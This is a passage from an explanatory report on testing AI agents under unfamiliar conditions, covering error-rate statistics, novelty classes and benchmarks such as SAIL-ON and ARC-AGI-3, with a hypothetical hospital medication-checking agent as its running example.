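If the hospital allows 1 error in 1,000 orders and expects the agent to make 1 in 2,000, it needs to test the agent on about 31,500 orders, and the agent passes if it gets no more than 22 wrong. The shorter test, which requires 3,000 orders without an error, would fail an agent with the expected error rate 78% of the time.

Testers can also reuse old results by reweighting them. Suppose the hospital has already tried the agent on 1,500 orders for patients with healthy kidneys, with no errors, and 1,500 for patients with poor kidneys, with six errors. The raw error rate is 1 in 500. If only a tenth of real orders are for patients with poor kidneys, the reweighted estimate is 1 in 2,500, which is within the claim, even though the agent was wrong on 1 in 250 orders for those patients. Wiesbrock warns that reweighting also changes the statistical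 uncertainty. Zero errors in 1,500 orders for patients with healthy kidneys supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 500 on the error rate for that group, so this test can't establish the overall claim.

That is why the hospital's claim sets a separate rate for those patients. Wiesbrock makes the same argument about an obstacle detector that may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. Suppose light-skinned and dark-skinned people are equally common, and the detector misses one in 10 billion of the first group but one in 50 million of the second. The average is about one in 100 million, so the detector seems to meet the requirement even though it misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. The tester should therefore test each group separately, sampling the other conditions as they occur within that group, and require the detector to meet the rate for every group.

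The railway model is still a demonstration. Wiesbrock assumes equal frequencies where he has no data, ignores that drivers slow down near crossings, and leaves a detailed trial on a real AI system for later. Like a simulator, his model leaves out whatever its designers did not think of, but other people can read and correct it. If the hospital's model contained the line "unit of weight: kilograms, 100%", a nurse from the ward that uses pounds could point out the mistake.

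### Learning which conditions affect performance

The people who write a list of conditions may not know which ones affect the system. A developer can instead run the system in many conditions and learn from the results. The Pentagon's 2019 programme, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, paid four contractors a total of $20.9 million for work of this kind. DARPA (2019) said that autonomous systems could not tell their human partners when a change in weather or lighting affected their competence. The programme asked for systems that would record the conditions they had met, summarise their behaviour in rules such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly", and tell people how well they were likely to perform.

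*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes the system built by one contractor, BAE Systems. The team used a simulator to make 80,000 images of driving scenes in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night. They trained a neural network on half of these to estimate the distance to obstacles, since the car had to manoeuvre around anything within 8 metres. A separate statistical model then looked for groups of conditions associated with changes in the network's accuracy or internal activity. The team called each recurring pattern of internal activity a "strategy". If the network responds to a dark image with a strategy it normally uses only in sunshine, the system can flag the mismatch.

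The results from the programme's second year sound better than they are:

| Measure | Result | What it does not mean |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: how well the monitor identified the conditions that control performance | Over 95% | That the car could handle 95% of driving situations |
| Correctness: how often it predicted the network's strategy | 90% | That the network was right 90% of the time |
| Fidelity: how often performance fell within the predicted band | 80% with a summary of a few conditions, 99% with full detail | That the network performed well, since the monitor can correctly predict poor performance |

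"Coverage" here does not have its more common meaning, the share of cases that a system takes on instead of deferring. Correctness rose to 100% when the monitor predicted a range of likely strategies instead of a single one, which is easier. Fidelity comes closest of the three to measuring competence, but a wide band is easier to hit, and Planer and Sierchio do not give the band's width.

They also measured the network's competence on the images they had used to train it. All the conditions came from one simulator and one driving task, so the results provide little evidence about conditions the simulator's designers never varied. The learned conditions also did not correspond neatly to human ideas such as "dusk", which made them hard to use in a written claim.

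The hospital probably couldn't examine the internal activity of a commercial model. But it could record the ward, the patient's age, the number of other drugs and the length of the doctor's notes for each test order, and look for the conditions in which errors are common. A good agent would make too few errors to reveal a pattern. At 1 error in 1,000, a test of 3,000 orders would produce about three. The hospital would have to add many deliberately difficult orders, then weight the results by how often each kind of order occurs in practice to estimate the overall error rate.

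### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Both approaches so far describe the surroundings in which a system works. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead describe what each task requires, to compare tasks from different fields. Their 18 scales run from 0 to 5 and above and cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's minds. In one of their examples, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room. Working out where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

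A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a separate predictor to estimate whether the model would answer a question correctly. The predictor used the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. It did not use the question's wording or the model's own confidence.

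They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks. It fell to 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from training, and to 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the wording of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its performance fell further on unfamiliar ones.

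Zhou and colleagues blame the decline on their data. The 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and few questions were too hard for the best models. They expect broader data to restore the lost accuracy, but have not shown that it does. The shortage of hard questions is probably a greater problem for today's models, which are much stronger than the ones they tested.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. In the 2025 version of the work, however, GPT-4o's score of 0.88 was an AUROC, not a percentage of correct predictions, and it applied to familiar tasks. The score on withheld tasks was 0.85.

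*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to predict whether coding agents would complete a task. It gave each language model and each harness an ability score, and each task a difficulty score. The chance of success depends on model ability plus harness ability minus task difficulty. A result of 0 means a 50% chance, and a result of 2 means an 88% chance. The method estimated a new task's difficulty from the instructions, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution.

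For new tasks, the best AUROC on each of four benchmarks ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. On two benchmarks that Ge and colleagues withheld entirely, different versions of the method scored between 0.67 and 0.74. These figures are less impressive because they combine results from many agents, and predicting each agent's average success rate was enough to score between 0.66 and 0.73 on the new tasks. Someone who deploys an agent also has no correct solution to help estimate a task's difficulty. When the researchers used only the task instructions, their scores fell to between 0.71 and 0.79.

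The hospital could not use such a predictor to decide which orders the agent may approve, because it needs the agent to succeed 99.9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Even on familiar tasks, their predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on average, which is ten times the hospital's entire allowance for errors. A predictor would be more useful for choosing which kinds of order to test first. For example, if the agent is weak at noticing what it doesn't know, the hospital could begin with orders that involve incomplete records.

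### Claims about general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no operational domain until someone chooses a use for it. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this makes it intractable to evaluate the model's safety in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

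For each use, assessors consider the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at risk. They look for hazards in combinations of these. In one of Khlaaf's examples, considering health, training data and race together shows that a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on skin tones that were not properly represented in its training images.

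The hospital can therefore make a claim about checking orders even if the model's developer cannot make one about everything the model does. The claim would not cover another department's use of the same model to write discharge letters. The hospital can also narrow the domain by restricting the agent's tools. For instance, an agent without a web browser cannot base a dose on a website that no pharmacist has checked.

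For doctors' free-text notes, the hospital can write a rule based on how a note changes the order instead of listing what notes might contain. If a note changes the dose, timing or route given in the order's fields, the agent passes the order to a pharmacist. The agent still has to understand the note to apply this rule, so the hospital has to test the agent with many different wordings.

A narrow claim also means losing some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive. The hospital can recover part of that flexibility by stating which changes the agent should adapt to and which should make it stop. For example, it might require the agent to handle a new drug from a familiar family once the dosing database has an entry for it, but to defer whenever a patient's record is missing.

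## Building tests from classes of unfamiliar situations

The hospital cannot list every surprise its invented agent will meet, but it can sample kinds of surprise. A novelty class is a kind of unfamiliar change from which a tester can make many cases. In the class "a measurement arrives in a different unit", the tester can vary the measurement, the unit, the ward, the patient and the drug. If the hospital tests only one case, such as a ward that switches to pounds, a supplier who hears about the test can program the agent to expect exactly that.

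Researchers call the wider subject open-world learning. Its aim, according to Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, is to build machines that can detect, characterise and adapt to "structurally unexpected" changes. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such novelties, which require revising a system's model of the world, from outliers, which are rare events that the model already allows for. For example, a patient who weighs 200 kilograms is an outlier, but a change in what a ward means by the number in the weight field is a novelty.

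### Sorting surprises into classes

Much of the method comes from SAIL-ON, a completed DARPA research programme that began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020). DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelties as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. In it, DARPA objected that researchers usually tested their systems on novelties they had created themselves. DARPA therefore had some teams write software to generate novelties, others build agents, and a government team check the results.

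The programme sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events (*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, 2023). *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) adds one example of each to a version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The new object is a pig or block in an unfamiliar colour, and the new agent is a fan that blows things sideways. The changed relation is the position of the slingshot, which moves to the other side of the screen, and the changed rule is gravity, which pulls upwards.

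Another way to sort novelties is by their effect on the task. In *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an agent moves around a grid of squares and needs a key to get through a door. A "barrier" makes the task longer (for example, the door now needs two keys), a "shortcut" makes it shorter (the door is no longer locked), and a "delta" leaves the length unchanged (the door needs a different key). *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds nuisance novelties, which don't affect the task. A hospital needs some of these in its tests, such as a new colour scheme on the order form, to catch an agent that defers when it should carry on as before.

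Goel and colleagues also stress that novelty is relative to the agent. A drug that is new to the hospital may be familiar to a language model that read about it in training, so the tester should invent a drug with its own name and dosing rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and introduces text games whose hidden rules contradict common sense. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work has no effect.

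The hospital's five classes could be:

| Class | Example of the change | What varies from case to case | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object | A drug that did not exist when the agent was set up | Drug family, dosing rule, patient, whether the database has an entry | Check the order if there is an entry; otherwise defer |
| Changed property | A ward records weight in pounds | Measurement, unit, ward, whether a notice announced the change | Convert if a notice gives the unit; otherwise defer |
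| Altered rule | The hospital halves a drug's maximum daily dose for people over 75 | Drug, limit, patient group, starting date | Apply the new limit from that date |
| New goal | The hospital wants to save a scarce antibiotic for patients who have no alternative | Drug, list of alternatives, length of the shortage | Reject orders for patients who have a listed alternative |
| Other agents behave differently | New doctors split one dose across two orders, so that each looks safe | Which staff or software, how they split the dose | Add the orders together before judging them |

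Each row contains many narrower classes. Weights in pounds and kidney results in an unfamiliar unit are both changed properties, but an agent might cope with one and not the other. Even a narrow class can supply plenty of cases. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), for example, agents have to discover hidden rules from four families. Each rule in one family is a weighted sum of several inputs, so changing the weights produces a new case of the same kind.

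A test case is useful only if the change affects what the system should do. Switching a ward to pounds tests nothing if the dose doesn't depend on weight. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated this check for agents that work at a computer's command line. Their software, AGNI, starts from a task that a model has solved and looks for assumptions behind the solution, such as that the agent can save files in a certain folder. It then makes one assumption false and keeps the new task only if the old solution fails, a revised one works, and a strong model solves the task at least once.

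These checks also ensure that every task is solvable, as in NovPhy. Such tests measure adaptation well, but they don't penalize an agent that never defers. The hospital also needs cases where the right response is to stop, so the table includes drugs without a database entry and unannounced changes of unit.

### Running a trial

NovelGym, NovPhy and the SAIL-ON evaluations all follow roughly the same procedure. At the hospital, one trial would go like this:

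1. Set up the agent without any novelty. Researchers train an agent from scratch at this point. The hospital would give a finished model its instructions, its tools and some ordinary orders.
2. Measure its success rate on more ordinary orders. This is the baseline.
3. Introduce the change at a random point, without telling the agent.
4. Record its first few decisions after the change.
5. Let it carry on, with only the feedback it would get in real use, such as a pharmacist's correction the next day.
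6. After a fixed number of orders, measure its success rate again.
7. Wipe whatever the agent has learned and start the next trial with a new case.

Gamage and colleagues ran 40 such trials for each combination of a novelty and a physical skill. Each trial had a random number of ordinary tasks, between 1 and 40, followed by 40 altered ones. The random number stops an agent from scoring well by announcing a change at the usual moment. Wiping the agent's memory between trials stops it from using what it learned about a novelty in one trial to prepare for the next.

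The hospital should also run some trials in which nothing changes, because an agent that is always reporting changes will eventually be right. And it should repeat some trials after telling the agent what has changed, but not what to do about it. Singh and colleagues use this version to separate failure to notice from failure to cope:

share of the loss recovered = (success when told − success when not told) ÷ (baseline − success when not told)

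Suppose the agent handles 95% of ordinary orders correctly, 55% after a hidden change and 85% after a change it knows about. Telling the agent about the change recovers 30 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 75%, so most of the loss comes from failing to discover the change. A rule that wards must announce new units would then help more than a cleverer agent.

### Measuring the reaction

Suppose in another trial the agent decides 99 of 100 ordinary orders correctly before a ward switches to pounds. After the switch, it gets 4 of the first 10 orders right, 2 of the next 4, and all of the remaining 26.

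| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Orders from the change until the agent reports it, counting the order on which it does so | 9 orders |
| False alarms | Reports of a change when nothing has changed | None in 100 orders |
| Immediate loss | Baseline success rate minus the rate just after the change | 99% − 40% = 59 points |
| Speed of recovery | Orders that pass before performance settles again | 14 orders |
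| Final performance | Success rate once performance has settled | 100% |

The agent's final performance is perfect, but it made eight wrong decisions before reaching it. Those errors would be harmless in a game, but in the hospital each could be an overdose, so errors during recovery matter as much as final performance. Gamage and colleagues partly account for them by averaging success over all the tasks after the change, which gives 80% here. The hospital should count deferrals separately, because if the agent had passed every order from the ninth onwards to a pharmacist, it would have been safe but would not have adapted.

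A fair measure of detection delay starts when the change first becomes observable, as in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023). For example, if weights switch to pounds but the first three would be believable in either unit, nobody could notice the change before the fourth, so the delay is counted from there.

Raising the alarm on weaker evidence shortens an agent's detection delay but causes more false alarms. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) studies this trade-off in rain gauges. A blocked gauge reports zero rain, which is also the most common correct reading, so software that waits for several days of data raises fewer false alarms but leaves a broken gauge in service longer. The hospital has the same difficulty with wrong but believable weights. Tematelewo adds a third measure, missed alarms, because the detection delay means little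 if it leaves out the faults the software never found.

SAIL-ON's evaluators counted a trial as a correct detection only if the agent had raised no earlier false alarm. This rule is sensible, but it makes the score depend on the length of the trial. An agent that raises a false alarm on 1 ordinary order in 100 has a 67% chance of getting through 40 orders without one. At 2,000 orders a day, the same agent would interrupt the pharmacists with 20 false alarms daily. The hospital should therefore also report false alarms per order, and set the alarm's sensitivity using novelty classes that are not in the final test. Feeney and colleagues separated the classes this way with images from a version of Minecraft, using five novel classes for tuning and 44 others for testing. They found that the detectors with the best overall scores could do worse than simpler ones when avoiding false alarms mattered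 most.

Balloch and colleagues demonstrate the measures on a single change. Their agent practised for 500,000 steps in a room with two keys and one door, and then they changed which key opened the door. Just after the change, the agent scored 0.05 on a scale where acting at random scores zero. It scored 0.22 after one more attempt and levelled off at 0.8 after about 300,000 further steps.

Agents with similar final performance can recover at very different speeds. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, every agent eventually returned to a success rate of at least 92% after each harmful change, but recovery took from about 66,000 to 854,000 interactions with the game. Which agents recovered fastest depended on the novelty. When a fence surrounded the trees that the agents needed, those that combined planning with learning recovered about ten times as fast as those that only learned, but when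 the crafting table caught fire, one of the agents that only learned was the fastest.

Agents can also fail to adapt to changes that would help them. Goel and colleagues placed a chest in the game that contained every ingredient the agents had to collect. The planning agents reconsidered their plans only when an action failed, and since nothing failed, they never adapted to the chest.

### How agents and people have done

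*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the SAIL-ON evaluations of Monopoly, in which evaluators changed one feature at some point in a run of 100 games. The agent's developers still did not know what changes were possible when they published their results. Their agent was the best on most measures, and won 76% of unaltered games against three standard opponents.

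The agent's detection rate was a poor predictor of how well it coped with a change. It detected only 32% of the medium and hard changes to the board's arrangement but won about 80% of those games. It detected 48% of the hardest new kinds of object or action but won only 29% of those games, while its best competitor won 43%. Averaging the results over all the classes would have hidden this weakness.

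NovPhy compares agents with people. Gamage and colleagues applied their eight novelties to five physical skills, such as rolling and sliding objects, and tested 11 agents on the 40 combinations. They also recruited 47 people, none of them experienced at the game. The people correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, nearly always on the first altered task. Four of the agents had to detect changes themselves. The best of these did so in about 45% of trials, and took around eight tasks when it succeeded.

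People also adapted better. Averaged over the eight novelties, they passed 84% of their final tasks, while the best agent passed about 45%. The gap was widest when the slingshot moved to the other side: people passed 97% and every agent scored zero. When gravity pulled upwards, people passed 92%, while the best agent, which fired at random, passed 3%. This was partly because the learning agents aimed with a supplied calculator that assumed normal conditions, which they couldn't change.

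Two agents beat people on one novelty, in which wooden balls became magnetic. They passed 75% and 72% of their final tasks, against 69% for people. But people had only four altered tasks in each trial, while the agents had 40, and these two agents were still behind people after four. The researchers also told the two agents when the change occurred.

These agents are now old, and language models adapt much faster. In *Learn2Play Bench*, they play each of 20 unfamiliar games only five or ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 across its attempts, while the top human players averaged 53.5. The humans had a higher peak score (84.3 against 80.1), but the researchers chose them by peak score, which favours them on that measure.

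Current models still perform much worse when an assumption fails. Singh and colleagues tested seven models, and all of them did worse on the altered tasks. A model's score on the original tasks did not reliably predict how far its score would drop. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%.

### What passing supports

Cases from one class tend to succeed or fail together, as the orders from the ward that uses pounds would, so each class counts as one piece of evidence, however many cases it contains.

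Suppose the hospital writes a long list of narrow classes and draws some at random. It decides beforehand what counts as passing a class, say at least 297 correct decisions out of 300. If the agent can pass a share q of the classes on the list, its chance of passing n of them in a row is qⁿ. Setting this equal to 5%, as in the calculation for single orders, gives q = 0.05^(1/n):

| Classes drawn, all passed | Share of the listed classes the agent can pass, with 95% confidence |
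|---|---|
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

To support the 95% claim, the hospital needs 93 classes instead of 59 if the agent fails one, and 124 if it fails two. As before, the hospital must set the number of allowed failures in advance. Even an agent that can pass 99% of the classes has only a 55% chance of passing 59 in a row.

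NovPhy has eight novelties, so passing them all would support only the claim that an agent can handle at least 69% of such novelties. The result would not fully support even that claim, because the designers chose one novelty for each level instead of drawing them at random.

More cases per class do little to make up for too few classes. Let ρ be the correlation between two cases from the same class. If ρ is 0, success on one says nothing about the other, and if it is 1, they always have the same result. When a test has m cases in each class, the variance of its average success rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the cases were independent. Dividing the total number of cases by this factor gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For 10 classes of 1,000 cases each and a correlation of 0.2:

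10,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.2) = 10,000 ÷ 200.8 ≈ 50

A tester who treated all 10,000 cases as independent and saw no errors would claim a failure rate below 0.03%. With 50 independent cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6%. Cutting the test to 100 cases per class would barely change this limit, since those 1,000 cases are still equivalent to 48 independent ones. Spreading the original 10,000 cases over 100 classes would make them equivalent to about 480. These figures are approximate, partly because ten classes are too few to estimate the correlation well.

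The hospital can't solve this by relabelling its cases. If it counts the switch to pounds in each ward as a separate class, it still has only one class. Drawing at random from a list fixed in advance avoids the problem.

Testing 59 classes with 300 orders each means marking 17,700 decisions, which would take pharmacists 885 hours at three minutes per order. But testers who introduce a change know what they changed, so their software can often compute the right answer. The pharmacists then need to check only a sample of those answers.

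### Surprises that nobody imagined

The calculation requires a random draw, but nobody can draw at random from all possible novelties, a space that Goel and colleagues call "unbounded". If the agent passes 59 classes, the hospital can draw statistical conclusions only about the classes its testers could generate. For example, if everyone who wrote the list assumed that a record describes one patient, the list would have no class for newborn twins whose orders both arrive under their mother's name.

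The hospital cannot remove this objection with a formula. It can only make its list more like the surprises that will occur, and try to find out how much the list leaves out.

A hospital can first check that its list isn't full of easy classes. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) argues that evaluators should separate an agent's ability from the difficulty of the novelties it faced. Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, estimate that difficulty without using the agents under test. They had 50 randomly acting players play Angry Birds levels with and without a novelty, and measured how far the set of winning shots moved or shrank. Agents built to handle novelty later passed 39% of the levels with novelties rated easy, 39% of those rated medium and 22% of those rated hard. The method identified the hard group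 but could not tell easy from medium, and it misjudged some individual novelties. It is good enough to show a hospital that its list contains nothing difficult, but not to predict the result for a particular class.

If the supplier doesn't know the classes, as in the Monopoly evaluations, it can't tune the agent to them, so a pass is better evidence about the rest of the list. Secrecy doesn't fill gaps in the list, though. The hospital also has to keep some classes in reserve, because each one stops being secret once the supplier learns why its agent failed.

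Independent authors can fill some of the gaps, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many classes they have both missed. Suppose one team writes 40 classes and another writes 30, with 20 in common. The first team thought of two-thirds of the second team's classes. If it also thought of two-thirds of all possible classes, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing. The true number is probably higher, because two teams of pharmacists have similar training and will overlook similar things. A nurse, a database technician and someone from another hospital would make a better second team.

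Software can also write tests. AGNI identifies assumptions from what a model did, so it may find one that no person would think to write down. However, Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to generate the changes and to check that the tasks were solvable, so the test leaves out any change that GPT-5.5 could not generate or could never overcome.

Incident records are the best remedy for gaps in the list, because they contain surprises that no test author chose. The hospital could have its test authors write the list using only older records, then check whether it covers the surprises of the past two years. If 18 of 20 recent surprises belong to a listed class, and those 20 are a fair sample, the hospital can be 95% confident that the list covers at least 72% of surprises of the kind it records. The authors can learn from the other two what they overlooked.

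The records have gaps too, because they include only situations that people noticed and found surprising. A change that people barely notice can still mislead an agent. If two columns in the dosing database switched places, a pharmacist would hardly notice, but the agent might read the maximum dose as the usual one.

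## Reading the results of adaptation tests

Writing and marking unfamiliar cases takes a lot of work, so a hospital may hope to rely on a public test that others have already run. A prominent one is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn something new. The best score rose from about 0.5% to 100% in eight months. The rise came partly from better models and partly from better software around them, and a hospital that buys the model does not automatically get that software.

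### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects so that players could not rely on knowledge from elsewhere. Players have to try things, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

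The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games. These could leak, because the models run on outside companies' computers. It keeps another 55 games fully private for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones. The foundation also made them work differently so that practice on the public games would help less.

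The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and calculates:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes 20 actions where people took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count as actions. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the game's score and the last a third. The overall score is the average over all the games.

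Counting actions penalises blind searching, which can otherwise look like adaptation. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested an untrained program that simply explored six early games systematically, keeping track of where it had been. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time did.

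Very different agents can get similar scores. An agent that finishes every level but takes 26% more actions than people scores 63%, while one that matches people on the first four of five levels but never finishes the last scores 67%. A hospital might tolerate a slow agent, but if an agent could never manage the hardest kind of order, a pharmacist would have to check every order of that kind. A verifier should therefore ask for the results level by level.

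A score of 100% is also a higher standard than average human performance, because the human baseline excludes people who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How the scores rose

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored about 0.5%. If every game had five levels, an agent could get that score by finishing only the easy first level, at human speed, in four of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%.

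In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% on the standard harness, which offers every model the same simple interface, and 99.9% on a "provider adapter", a harness that uses memory features from the model's own developer. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by 18 November, when TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the score alongside users' complaints of faults in the model. The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a large gap between the harnesses for other new models too:

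| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not given |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest. When Gemini 4 Argon is run with its adapter, however, it easily beats Claude Fable 5.2's standard-harness score.

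### What the harness changed

OpenAI had looked into the harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly at simple puzzle games even though it had solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers found two causes. After every move, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the record of moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the history could hold no more than 42 screens.

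OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" lets the model see its earlier thinking, and "compaction" summarises history instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as much text.

The provider adapter gave GPT-6 Astra the same two features. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, which hides part of the adapter's effect. With reasoning set to "high" on both harnesses, the adapter raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even with reasoning switched off. In these games, remembering earlier discoveries helped Astra more than thinking harder about each move.

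The thinking setting mattered much more on the standard harness, where raising it improved the score and, unexpectedly, lowered the cost. At "medium", Astra scored 38.6% and the test cost $48,090. At "max", it scored 62.7%, and the test cost $26,098 because Astra needed fewer moves.

Harnesses also matter outside games. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to GPT-6 Astra and to ProofCouncil, a harness built around the same model. Astra alone solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil cost about fifty times as much, which is too large a difference to be chance, but its two extra solutions could be luck.

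Comparisons between models can easily mix up these effects. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but as Constantin notes, only Astra had the adapter. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2% rests on a worse comparison, because OpenAI's figure comes from a different harness and from the easier public games.

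### Which score is the right one

OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model alone, and that testers should use the settings customers get. A company benefits from the higher score, but the argument is sound when testers want to know how a product will perform.

The foundation originally worried that a harness could contain its designers' own solutions. To test this, it had researchers build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the other public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness's builders had in effect solved some of the games for the model. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore said that official scores would use no special harness.

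After OpenAI published its results, François Chollet, one of the foundation's founders, narrowed the restriction to harnesses made for the benchmark. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder reads this as a concession that the earlier test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet also acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even.

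The foundation's objection to custom harnesses does not apply to Astra's 99.9%, because the adapter's features were not made for these games and the score came from the semi-private set. The objection fully applies to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, in which Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens. The harness scored 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with two Claude models, but only on the public games. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. A hospital could not redo a wrong approval this way, because it would learn of the mistake only after the patient had received the dose.

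The standard harness is a reasonable starting point for choosing between models, although it handicaps models that depend on access to their earlier reasoning. For deciding whether to trust a system in use, the right configuration to test is the one the organisation will run, which may be neither of the foundation's two.

Suppose the invented hospital starts a new conversation for every order to keep patients' records apart. Its agent then loses its reasoning after each order, much as Astra did after each move on the standard harness, so the adapter's 99.9% is irrelevant. If a pharmacist tells the agent that a ward has switched to pounds, the agent won't have that information for the next order unless the hospital gives it somewhere to store it.

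If the hospital instead keeps one long conversation with compaction, where the software periodically summarises the history, a summary may leave out the fact about pounds. A short test would miss this, so the hospital should announce a change, run enough ordinary orders to trigger several summaries, and then send an order that depends on the change. The test should use the same thinking setting as daily work.

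### How adaptation tests wear out

Unseen test cases lose their value if developers can train on very similar ones. The foundation thinks this happened to its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition was 24% in 2025. Faisal reports that it was 91.25% a year later.

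*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could achieve this without seeing any of the secret tasks. The developer asks a model to invent tasks similar to the public ones and solve them, uses a program to check the solutions, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. After millions of tasks, hardly any puzzle of that type is new to the model. Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't help if they closely resemble the public ones.

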